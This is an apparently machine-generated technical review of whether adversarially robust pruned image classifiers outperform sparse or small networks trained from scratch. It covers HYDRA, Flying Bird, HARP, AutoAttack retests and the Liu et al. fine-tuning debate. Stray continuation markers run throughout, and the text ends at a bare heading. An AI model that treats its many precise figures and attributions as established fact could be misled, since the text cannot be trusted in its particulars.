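HYDRA chooses which weights to keep by training their importance scores on the adversarial loss. Sehwag and colleagues froze the large network's weights during this step and started each score in proportion to the weight's size. The mask keeps the same fraction of weights in every layer, choosing those with the highest scores. Because the mask changes in jumps, it gives the scores no useful gradient. HYDRA therefore computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each mask entry and applies it directly to the score. This also updates the scores of weights outside the mask, so they can displace weights inside it. After 20 epochs the mask is final, and fine-tuning starts from the surviving weights' values in the large network.

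The table compares HYDRA with sparse networks trained from scratch, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The unpruned network had a robust accuracy of 51.9%.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Robust accuracy, HYDRA | Robust accuracy, sparse from scratch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.53 million | 49.5 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 0.76 million | 48.7 | 42.3 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 0.15 million | 41.7 | 24.6 | 17.1 |

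The gap grows mainly because the scratch network loses 21 points between 90% and 99% sparsity, while the pruned network loses about 8. At 99%, the scratch network is also far less robust than a narrow dense network. In the same group's 2019 experiments, a dense VGG-16 with about 0.15 million weights, also trained from scratch, had a robust accuracy of 37.8% against a somewhat weaker attack. The dense network is the better baseline at that size, and HYDRA's lead over it would be about 4 points instead of 17.

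The sparse network may do so badly because its random mask leaves most of the first layer's filters with no weights. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 in total. If every layer loses 99% of its weights, only 17 remain there. Scattered at random, they land in about 15 filters, and the other 49 receive nothing from the image. About three quarters of the weights left in the second layer then read from these blank channels. With 90% of the weights removed, about 60 of the 64 filters still have at least one weight. HYDRA can avoid blank channels by choosing its mask well, even if the values of the inherited weights are of no use.

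Cut-off filters can't explain all of the damage, however. The same group trained a small network, a VGG4, with three quarters of its weights missing, and it lost a much larger share of its accuracy under adversarial training than under ordinary training. Cut-off filters would hurt both kinds of training, so adversarial training seems to need more connections for other reasons too.

The arithmetic above assumes a random mask, but the HYDRA paper doesn't specify how the mask for the scratch networks was drawn or how long they were trained. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, treat this baseline as equivalent to their own, which uses random connections that stay fixed throughout training. HYDRA's networks got 220 epochs in total, so if the scratch networks got the usual 100, some of the gap at 90% and 95% could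 come from the shorter training. More epochs would be less likely to fix a network that receives almost nothing from its first layer.

### Pruning partway through training

HYDRA keeps all the weights until the large network has finished training. If the extra capacity is useful throughout training, removing it earlier should reduce robustness. *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning* (Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues, 2021) starts with a dense network and removes channels during training.

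They gave each channel a trainable number and switched the channel off when its number fell below zero. A switched-off channel kept its weights, so it could be switched back on. The adversarial loss and a penalty for exceeding a target amount of computation pushed these numbers in opposite directions. Pruning began at epoch 20, and the set of active channels stopped changing at epoch 240. To save time, they trained against a single-step attack instead of PGD.

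On CIFAR-10, they compared their networks with the ResNets that Ye and colleagues had pruned with ADMM. Both groups used PGD with ten steps.

| Approximate weights | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | ADMM, from ResNet-18 | 64.52 | 38.01 |
| 40,000 | In-train pruning, from ResNet-20 | 70.73 | 39.31 |
| 160,000–170,000 | ADMM, from ResNet-18 | 73.36 | 43.17 |
| 160,000–170,000 | In-train pruning, from ResNet-20 | 79.67 | 43.22 |

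The ResNet-20 has 270,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the full ResNet-18. A much smaller starting network, dense for only part of training, therefore gave equal or slightly better robustness. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that the smallest ResNet performed the same whichever of four parents they pruned it from. However, the ResNet-20 is deeper and narrower, and the researchers didn't train its pruned shapes from scratch. The pruned networks' gains of about six points in clean accuracy could come from the architecture alone.

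A more controlled test in the same paper compares pruning during training with pruning after training, using the same architectures and the same single-step adversarial training. When pruning after training, a reinforcement-learning agent chose how much to remove from each layer, and 30 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning followed. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

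| Network | Computation kept | Pruned after training | Pruned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 70% | 78.89 / 40.39 | 80.63 / 39.27 |
| | 50% | 77.11 / 39.65 | 80.32 / 40.14 |
| | 30% | 66.97 / 33.89 | 72.88 / 34.33 |
| ResNet-56 | 70% | 82.78 / 42.47 | 84.52 / 36.91 |
| | 50% | 81.88 / 41.78 | 84.56 / 36.78 |
| | 30% | 74.75 / 36.95 | 83.40 / 36.89 |

Vemparala and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly robust, which holds for ResNet-20 and for the most heavily pruned ResNet-56. At the two milder pruning levels, however, ResNet-56 was five to six points more robust when pruned after training. In-train pruning gave higher clean accuracy in every comparison. The methods may just trade off clean and robust accuracy differently, in which case neither result is much evidence of how long a network needs the extra capacity.

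The paper also compares its in-train VGG-16 with a version of HYDRA that removes half of the filters. The in-train network had similar robust accuracy (38.36% against 38.00%) and far higher clean accuracy (82.54% against 52.90%). It was probably the larger network, although the reported counts are 5.51 million weights for it and 7.65 million for HYDRA. The HYDRA count is half of VGG-16's weights, but removing half the filters from every layer leaves only about a quarter, or 3.8 million.

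### Masks that move during training

Some methods never train a dense network. They start with random weights and a sparse mask at the target size, then periodically drop some active weights and activate the same number of inactive ones. The network is always as sparse as the final one, but over the course of training, many more weights are trained than the final network keeps.

Özdenizci and Legenstein's method, Bayesian connectivity sampling, writes each weight as

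$$w_j=\sigma_j\max(\theta_j,0)$$

where the sign $\sigma_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and never changes, and training adjusts the strength $\theta_j$. If the strength falls below zero, the connection disappears and a randomly chosen inactive one replaces it. The method also adds random noise to each gradient step, which keeps some connections changing. In Bayesian terms, it samples from networks that have low adversarial loss and few connections.

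Özdenizci and Legenstein compared their method, which rearranges connections during training, with two kinds of fixed mask. One was random, and the other had the same number of connections in each layer as their method's final network, so that it differed only in staying fixed. They concluded that robust sparse training works because the connections are rearranged. They also tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at up to hundredfold compression and report that their method outperformed both HYDRA and ADMM.

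This is strong evidence against the idea that all the weights must be present at once. The method picks new connections at random, so it needs neither gradients for the inactive weights nor a dense network to guide the choice.

Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020), in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*, made a less random choice. At the end of each epoch, their method removes the smallest active weights and brings back inactive ones with the largest momentum, a running average of past gradients. It gives more weights to layers with more momentum, so the user sets only the total. Dynamic network rewiring minimizes

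$$\beta\left[L(\theta\odot m,x,y)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l\|\theta_l\odot m_l-z_l\|^2\right]+(1-\beta)\,L(\theta\odot m,\hat{x},y)$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is its perturbed version, and $z_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ as they were at the start of the epoch. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The squared term, borrowed from ADMM, discourages large changes to the weights within an epoch.

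Kundu and colleagues compressed networks more than twentyfold on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with no significant loss of clean or robust accuracy compared with unpruned networks. Their networks were more accurate on both measures than networks pruned with ADMM or with lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of weights. Training took 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, without pre-training or fine-tuning. However, they tested robustness with only seven rounds of PGD and a single-step attack. ADMM also needs the user to set a pruning ratio for each layer, so poorly chosen ratios could explain some of its lower accuracy.

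### Is it the movement or the layer ratios?

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison of fixed and moving masks. Its method, Flying Bird, changes the mask every 2,000 training steps. It removes the smallest active weights and activates the inactive ones with the largest gradients, starting them at zero. At first it replaces half of the active weights each time, then gradually fewer.

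Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, this comes to about 35 changes. If the replaced share shrinks steadily throughout training, the method activates roughly nine times as many weights in total as the network has active at any one time. At 90% sparsity, that is almost as many weights as the full network has, although some will have been activated more than once.

The table compares Flying Bird with three sparse networks whose masks don't change during adversarial training. The "even" mask is random and removes the same share of weights from every layer. The "uneven" mask is also random, but the share it removes varies by layer according to a formula called Ideal Gas Quotas. The third mask keeps the largest weights of a fully trained dense network. All figures are robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, measured at the checkpoint that did best on a separate validation set.

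| Data and network | Weights removed | Even random mask | Uneven random mask | Mask from trained dense network | Flying Bird | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80% | 49.32 | 51.12 | 50.16 | 51.62 | 51.10 |
| | 90% | 47.09 | 49.74 | 49.31 | 50.97 | |
| | 95% | 45.64 | 48.82 | 47.08 | 49.62 | |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 80% | 46.14 | 48.57 | 47.90 | 48.43 | 48.33 |
| | 90% | 44.33 | 47.79 | 47.84 | 48.45 | |
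| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80% | 25.92 | 26.87 | 25.12 | 26.64 | 26.93 |
| | 90% | 24.06 | 26.22 | 24.45 | 26.14 | |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 80% | 22.38 | 23.60 | 22.98 | 22.75 | 22.76 |
| | 90% | 21.48 | 22.55 | 22.18 | 23.59 | |

Flying Bird beat the even random mask in all nine cases and the mask from the trained dense network in eight. It usually scored within a percentage point of the unpruned network or above it. Under AutoAttack at 80% sparsity, its ResNet-18 was about as robust as the unpruned one, with 47.55% against 47.41% on CIFAR-10 and 22.74% against 23.16% on CIFAR-100. A much larger Wide ResNet with 90% of its weights removed reached 54.27% under PGD, compared with 54.73% unpruned.

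But most of Flying Bird's advantage over the even mask comes from its uneven layer ratios, not from moving the mask. Flying Bird starts from the same layer ratios as the uneven mask and trains for the same number of epochs, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 the two need the same computation per image. The uneven mask beats the even one by 2.1 points on average, and moving it adds only 0.3. Flying Bird beats the uneven mask in just five of the nine cases, though these include all three with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it leads by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

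Differences this small may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tested Robust Bird, which takes its mask from a few epochs of ordinary training and then trains adversarially from the original random weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, they report a robust accuracy of 24.65% in one table and 25.83% in another, apparently with the same settings.

Uneven ratios can require more arithmetic on hardware that skips zeros. At 90% sparsity, the ResNet-18 with the uneven mask does 18% as much arithmetic as the unpruned network, compared with 10% for the even mask. This suggests that the uneven mask keeps more weights in the early layers, where each filter covers a larger feature map. Robustness doesn't require the extra arithmetic, though. The variant Flying Bird+, which also adjusts the number of active weights during training, reached 50.88% with about 9% of the unpruned network's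 arithmetic.

These results also help show whether a wide sparse shape is itself an advantage, which the comparisons with small dense networks left open. On CIFAR-10, the small dense ResNet-18s had robust accuracies of 49.04%, 46.81% and 45.99% at the three sizes, almost the same as networks with the even random mask. On CIFAR-100, they were 1.5 points behind those networks at the larger size and half a point behind at the smaller. A wide network with evenly scattered connections therefore has little or no advantage over a small dense one, but a wide network with well-chosen layer ratios does. The small dense networks may have had fewer weights than intended, since they used only 9% and 3% of the unpruned network's arithmetic at the 80% and 90% settings, where narrowing the layers evenly would leave about 20% and 10%. If so, the sparse shape has even less of an advantage than these results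 suggest.

The mask from the trained dense network is a weaker baseline than HYDRA. It required 200 epochs of dense adversarial training before the sparse network's own 200, but the sparse network probably restarted from the original random weights, as Robust Bird does, since the paper describes Robust Bird as an early-stopped version of this method. Robust Bird's masks performed within 0.8 points of these in every case, and finding them took roughly 2% of the computation needed to train the dense network adversarially. So the long training of the large network did little to improve the mask, at least when weight size determined which weights to keep.

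HYDRA chooses its mask more carefully and keeps the trained weights. Chen and colleagues didn't run HYDRA, and they point out that its CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 extra images, so the two papers' absolute figures aren't comparable. Gains over a random mask are a fairer measure. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, HYDRA gained 3.9 points over its scratch baseline, while Flying Bird gained 4.1 points over the even random mask and the fixed uneven mask gained 3.5. If HYDRA's baseline also had an even random mask, as seems likely, better layer ratios alone could produce nearly all the benefit HYDRA got from training a large network first.

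Between 80% and 95% sparsity, then, the extra weights don't all have to be present at once. Even changing which weights are active during training adds little once the layer ratios are good. Such changes probably matter more at 99%, because a random mask can cut off so much of the network. Özdenizci and Legenstein's results suggest that access to many weights over time is enough at 99% too, but the evidence comes mostly from one group's experiments.

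All of these sparse networks keep the large network's full width, so they have more filters than a narrow dense network even though most of their weights are zero. The results therefore don't show that a network with few filters could be trained from scratch as successfully as it could be pruned from a larger network.

### Recent results

*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) also studies moving masks, using three-layer networks at 99% sparsity whose connections change after every epoch. Its tests include adversarial attacks. The networks are trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, both of which are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10.

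*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) found a large advantage for pruning in spiking networks. The units in these networks send brief all-or-nothing pulses over several time steps, which can save energy on suitable chips. A pulse has no useful gradient, so training relies on approximations and is harder than usual. The study compared three ways to get a spiking VGG-16 with 90% of its weights removed. The first two trained the network from scratch, one with a random mask and the other with a mask from a pruned conventional network. The third took both the mask and the weights from the pruned network, then applied adversarial fine-tuning.

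| Spiking network, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, random mask | 87.4 | 62.4 | 11.9 |
| From scratch, mask from pruned network | 88.2 | 61.1 | 9.7 |
| Mask and weights from pruned network | 89.5 | 69.9 | 26.1 |

The attack is PGD, strengthened by trying several gradient approximations. Inheriting the mask alone didn't help, but inheriting the weights as well more than doubled robust accuracy at the larger budget. Short training is unlikely to explain this gap, since the scratch networks trained for up to 350 epochs and took 40.6 hours, compared with 24.5 hours for training, pruning, converting and fine-tuning the third network.

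But the inherited weights also had the advantage of coming from a conventional network, which is much easier to train adversarially than a spiking one. The conventional network also trained on extra images, and if the scratch networks didn't, some of the gap comes from the data. To test whether the large dense network was necessary, Schmolli and colleagues would have needed to train a sparse conventional network from scratch on the same data, then convert it to a spiking network in the same way.

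## Re-evaluation under stronger attacks

Most comparisons between pruned networks and scratch baselines used PGD, which can miss adversarial examples. When researchers retested pruned networks with AutoAttack, robust accuracy usually fell by two to seven points. HYDRA still beats its sparse scratch baseline at high pruning ratios. But Flying Bird, which never trains a dense network, beat HYDRA on CIFAR-10 in a benchmark that tested many methods under the same attack.

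### How a weak attack creates a false gap

Robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack fails, even if a stronger attack would succeed. Let $R$ be the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and $M$ the share that it could get wrong but where the attack finds no way to make it do so. The measured robust accuracy is $R+M$, and the measured gap between a pruned network and a scratch baseline is

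$$(R_{\text{pruned}}-R_{\text{scratch}})+(M_{\text{pruned}}-M_{\text{scratch}})$$

If the attack misses adversarial examples for the same number of images on both networks, both robust accuracies are too high, but the gap between them is correct. If it misses more on one network, that network looks more robust relative to the other than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two main reasons why PGD misses images. One is its fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a mediocre loss however many rounds it runs. The other is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Its gradient is

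$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability computed from the scores, and $y$ is the correct class. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, every term is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 could cause this without changing a single classification. One CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 81.3% and still scored 79.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack brought it down to 40.2%.

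AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and halves it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
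3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same.

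An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The measured robust accuracy can still be too high, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test. They ran it on 49 networks from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the defence ranked below that network, with 36.5% compared with 44.0%.

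Networks trained with standard adversarial training usually lost only three to five points on CIFAR-10. A false gap of one or two points between two such networks is therefore plausible, but one of 20 points is unlikely. A likely example of a small false gap is in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training*, where the small dense Wide ResNet led the pruned one on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points under PGD but by less than 0.3 under AutoAttack.

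### Three pruning methods retested

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, retested ATMC, ADMM and HYDRA on CIFAR-10 with 90% and 95% of the weights removed. They used a slightly extended AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. Each cell below gives the robust accuracy from the original paper or from running the method's own code, followed by the robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

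| Method | Network | 90% of weights removed | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC | ResNet-34 | 43.78 → 38.20 | 43.24 → 36.30 |
| ATMC | ResNet-18 | 41.83 → 36.90 | 42.75 → 35.70 |
| ADMM | ResNet-18 | 43.37 → 44.07 | 44.17 → 43.00 |
| ADMM | VGG-16 | 43.56 → 40.50 | 43.96 → 38.20 |
| HYDRA | Wide ResNet | 55.20 → 52.80 | 54.20 → 50.90 |
| HYDRA | VGG-16 | 49.50 → 46.70 | 48.70 → 45.10 |

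The small rise for one ADMM network probably comes from the choice of test images. With 1,000 images, chance alone can shift a result by about three points in either direction.

In all six rows, the drop is 0.8 to 2.7 points larger at 95% pruning than at 90%. PGD may therefore overestimate robustness more for sparser networks. In the original figures, the VGG-16 pruned with ADMM became slightly more robust as the pruning ratio rose, but under AutoAttack it lost 2.3 points.

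Sehwag and colleagues had already run AutoAttack on two of their own VGG-16 networks. Robust accuracy fell from 51.9% to 48.3% for the unpruned network and from 48.7% to 44.8% for the one with 95% of its weights removed. These drops of 3.6 and 3.9 points are nearly equal, so the stronger attack barely changed the estimated loss from pruning.

*Samples on Thin Ice* also examines which images a network misclassifies after pruning. For every CIFAR-10 test image, Piras and colleagues estimated the distance to the dense network's decision boundary, meaning the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. They then compared the dense and pruned networks' predictions on the unmodified images. For the VGG-16 pruned by 95% with HYDRA, 4.9% of all test images were classified correctly before pruning and incorrectly after, while 1.1% changed from incorrect to correct.

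The new errors were mostly on images close to the boundary. Across the 12 pruned networks, in 89% to 96% of pairs, an image that only the pruned network got wrong was closer to the boundary than one that both networks got right. The images that pruning corrected were also closer than those that both networks got wrong, but less consistently, in 64% to 80% of pairs.

This fits the idea that pruning moves the boundary only slightly. Piras and colleagues suggest weighting training images by their distance from the boundary to make pruned networks more accurate. However, an image very close to the dense network's boundary was not robust before pruning either. Changes in robust accuracy depend more on images about 8/255 away, so the finding explains lost clean accuracy better than lost robustness. The study also has no baseline trained from scratch. Images near the boundary tend to be hard, so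 a small network trained that way might misclassify many of them too.

### The benchmark of pruning methods

The survey *Adversarial Pruning*, which Piras and colleagues released in 2024 and revised for publication in 2025, includes a larger retest. Only nine of the 26 methods it covers had reported AutoAttack results, often for just a few networks. The team ran the code for ten methods on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They removed 90%, 95% or 99% of the weights, or 50%, 75% or 90% of the filters. This gave 168 combinations to test with AutoAttack on the full test sets, although training failed in some of them.

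For 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks, Piras and colleagues found a published PGD figure at the same or a similar pruning ratio. All 17 were higher than the team's own figures, by 1.7 to 6.4 points. But the team retrained the networks, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. They couldn't reproduce the published results of two other methods; their networks scored about 5 and 15 points lower.

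In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen and colleagues tested the same ResNet-18s with both PGD and AutoAttack, so their results separate the effect of the attack from that of retraining. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 3.7 to 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for the unpruned network and for the 80%-sparse networks from Robust Bird and both versions of Flying Bird. Within each dataset, the stronger attack changed the gaps between these networks by less than a point.

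The benchmark contains no small dense networks and no sparse networks with a fixed random mask. Flying Bird, which is sparse from the start, is the closest to a baseline trained from scratch. HARP, like HYDRA, prunes a trained robust network using importance scores, but also learns how much to remove from each layer. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 90% | VGG-16, 95% | VGG-16, 99% |
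|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 |
| HYDRA | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| Robust Bird | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 | 41.62 | 41.80 | 37.46 |
| Flying Bird | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 |

Flying Bird beat HYDRA in all six cases, by 0.1 to 4.9 points. Its leads at 99% add to the evidence from Özdenizci and Legenstein. The benchmark team couldn't include their method because of problems with its code.

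HARP beat Flying Bird at a 99% pruning ratio, by 3.5 points with ResNet-18 and 1.5 with VGG-16, so training a large network first may still help at extreme ratios. But part of HARP's advantage could come from better adversarial training. Its unpruned ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 46.9% for HYDRA's. The benchmark uses the same attack, architectures and pruning ratios for every method, but it doesn't equalize the training recipe or budget.

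On SVHN, Flying Bird beat HYDRA in five of six cases, but training was less reliable there. Flying Bird's ResNet-18 was 7.6 points more robust with 95% of its weights removed than with 90%, which is hard to explain except as a problem with training.

The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues used another attack to plot robust accuracy against perturbation size for the three best methods on CIFAR-10. HARP was the most robust against small perturbations and HYDRA against large ones, while Flying Bird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255. Flying Bird's advantage over HYDRA may therefore not hold when the adversary is allowed larger perturbations.

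Robust accuracy under AutoAttack also depends on how pruning is distributed across layers. When the team pruned by weight size alone, using a simple formula to set a different ratio for each layer gave 2.4 to 6.9 points more robust accuracy than removing the same share from every layer. This supports the PGD results of Chen and colleagues, in which random masks with uneven layer ratios outperformed those with even ratios.

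### Does the gap survive?

Sehwag and colleagues tested HYDRA's sparse scratch baselines only with PGD. A stronger attack should not raise the baselines' robust accuracy, so the PGD figure can serve as an upper limit. For VGG-16 with 95% of the weights removed, the scratch network had 42.3% robust accuracy under PGD, and the HYDRA network had 44.8% under AutoAttack. The gap under AutoAttack should therefore be at least 2.5 points. If AutoAttack also lowered the scratch network's accuracy by just under four points, as it did the HYDRA network's, the gap would be close to the 6.4 points measured with PGD.

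This inference assumes that AutoAttack is at least as strong on the scratch network as Sehwag and colleagues' PGD attack with 50 rounds and 10 restarts. It very likely is, since the one published attack that beat AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests did so by only 0.03 points. The inference also relies on a single training run for each network and covers only one architecture at one pruning ratio.

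The benchmark allows a rougher check at the other ratios. At a 99% pruning ratio, HYDRA's retrained VGG-16 had 35.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11 points above the original scratch network's 24.6% under PGD. The retrained network was trained without HYDRA's extra images, so the comparison probably understates the gap. At 90%, the check is inconclusive because the retrained network's 43.8% is below the scratch network's 45.6%, and HYDRA's original pruned network, tested on 1,000 images, is only 1.1 points above it at 46.7%.

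At 99% sparsity, however, the narrow dense VGG-16 from 2019 is the stronger baseline. If AutoAttack lowered its 37.8% robust accuracy by the usual three to five points, the retrained HYDRA network would be only about one to three points ahead.

PGD figures don't give a useful limit in the 2019 comparisons with small dense networks. Where the baseline trained successfully, pruning gained at most 4.9 points, and AutoAttack often lowers PGD accuracy by about that much. Ye and colleagues also chose checkpoints partly by their loss on test images under attack, which may favour checkpoints on which PGD happens to work badly. The pruned networks' leads of 21 points or more are more reliable. The baseline in those cases was a constant classifier, which scores the same under any attack, so the pruned networks would still lead unless AutoAttack broke them almost completely, which is unlikely after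 standard adversarial training.

Nobody seems to have retested the small dense networks from either 2019 study, HYDRA's sparse scratch networks, or the small dense networks and fixed random masks in *Sparsity Winning Twice*. The main comparisons of small dense and pruned networks under AutoAttack are therefore the 2022 and 2023 studies, whose results conflict.

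## The same comparison without adversarial training

If pruned networks also beat small networks trained from scratch under ordinary training, adversarial training can't be the reason pruning helps. In the 2019 VGG-16 experiments, pruning raised clean accuracy under both kinds of training, a first hint that adversarial training isn't the reason. Larger studies of ordinary training found that which network does better depends largely on how long and how well each was trained. Removing whole filters or layers gives little or no advantage over training from scratch at equal computation, but removing individual weights gives a small one, mainly on large datasets.

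### Equal epochs and equal computation

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, compared seven pruning methods with two baselines that train the small network from scratch. The first trains it for as many epochs as the large network. Because each epoch takes less computation in a small network, the second trains for more epochs to match the large network's total computation. On ImageNet, they at most doubled the epochs, so heavily pruned architectures still got less computation than the large networks. Neither baseline got extra training to match the pruned networks' fine-tuning, which took 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 after 160 epochs of training, and 20 on ImageNet after 90.

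The table shows a selection of their results for clean accuracy.

| Data and network | Removed | Pruned and fine-tuned | Scratch, equal epochs | Scratch, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 70% of filters | 93.60 | 93.30 | 93.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 90% of filters | 89.17 | 91.02 | 91.93 |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 50% of filters | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 95% of weights | 93.34 | 93.21 | 93.63 |
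| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 95% of weights | 94.19 | 92.91 | 93.44 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60% of weights | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

With filter pruning, the equal-computation baseline matched or beat the pruned network in almost every case, and its lead was larger at high pruning ratios. The training budget mattered most for a version of VGG-16 with a hundredth of the original weights. When this small network was trained from scratch for as many epochs as the full network, it lost nearly three points more accuracy relative to the full network than the pruned version did. Doubling the epochs closed that gap, even though the small network still used only a seventh of the full network's computation.

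Pruning individual weights gave a different result. At a 95% pruning ratio on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pruned network beat the equal-computation baseline in three of six cases, by 0.8 to 1.1 points, and did worse in the other three. On ImageNet it beat the baseline in three of four cases, by up to 1.2 points. The baseline networks were trained from scratch with the mask that pruning had found, which gave them an advantage over networks with a random mask.

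Liu and colleagues concluded that filter pruning is useful mainly for finding good layer widths. When one method removed 60% of VGG-16's filters, it left layers 2 to 7 almost intact but cut the later layers from 512 filters to between 48 and 217. Networks trained from scratch with such widths were as accurate as evenly narrowed networks with five times as many weights. In ResNets and DenseNets, pruning tended to narrow the layers almost evenly, and the resulting widths were often no better than those from an even cut. This may help explain why the 2019 studies of robust networks found larger gains from filter pruning in VGG-16 than in ResNets of similar size.

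### The fine-tuning schedule

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, replied that the pruned networks had performed worse because of poor fine-tuning. They repeated the ImageNet experiment on two filter-pruned versions of ResNet-34, changing the length of fine-tuning and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update.

| Training | ResNet-34-A | ResNet-34-B |
|---|---|---|
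| Pruned, 20 epochs, rate fixed at 0.001 | 72.91 | 72.50 |
| Pruned, 90 epochs, rate fixed at 0.001 | 72.94 | 72.58 |
| Pruned, 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.001 | 73.88 | 73.61 |
| Pruned, 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.01 | 73.88 | 73.67 |
| From scratch, 120 epochs | 73.62 | 73.33 |

Longer fine-tuning hardly helped by itself, but lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning added about a point and put the pruned networks ahead. Liu and colleagues probably saw no benefit from extending fine-tuning to 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 because they used the lowest learning rate from the original training.

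The pruned networks lead by only about 0.3 points, and the training budgets were unequal. The scratch networks trained for 120 epochs, while the pruned networks trained for 90 after the large network's full training. In the 2018 study, moving from equal epochs to equal computation raised the accuracy of the same two small networks by 0.26 and 0.36 points. Giving the scratch networks an equal budget could therefore erase the lead, although Wang and colleagues had already trained them until they seemed to have converged.

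Wang and colleagues also varied the pruning ratio. With 10% to 70% of the filters removed, the better of two fine-tuning schedules beat scratch training by 0.3 to 0.8 points. At 90% and 95%, pruning was better by 1.6 to 2.8 points in three cases and worse by 3.4 in the fourth, a ResNet-18 at 90%. They repeated that run with much the same result and had no explanation for it.

Their account of why the schedule matters starts with the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes to the input change the network's outputs. Its singular values measure how much the network stretches or shrinks those changes. Deep networks train most easily when all the singular values are close to 1, a condition called dynamical isometry. As a summary, the team used the mean

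$$\bar S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and $K$ is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. Pruning lowered this mean, more so at higher ratios, and fine-tuning gradually restored it.

In a seven-layer network without nonlinearities, trained on MNIST and pruned by 90%, even 900 epochs of fine-tuning gave at most 90.4% accuracy, compared with 92.8% from scratch. Adjusting the inherited weights to restore the singular values before fine-tuning raised accuracy to 92.8% in 90 epochs. But the same adjustment helped in only one of three other small networks, so the explanation is less certain for practical architectures. It may also apply poorly to robust networks, because adversarial training discourages the network from amplifying small changes to the input.

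The objection about fine-tuning doesn't apply to HYDRA, because Sehwag and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned networks for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and fell smoothly. A mismatch in HYDRA's comparison would more likely come from how the networks were trained from scratch.

### Pruning Llama-3.1-8B

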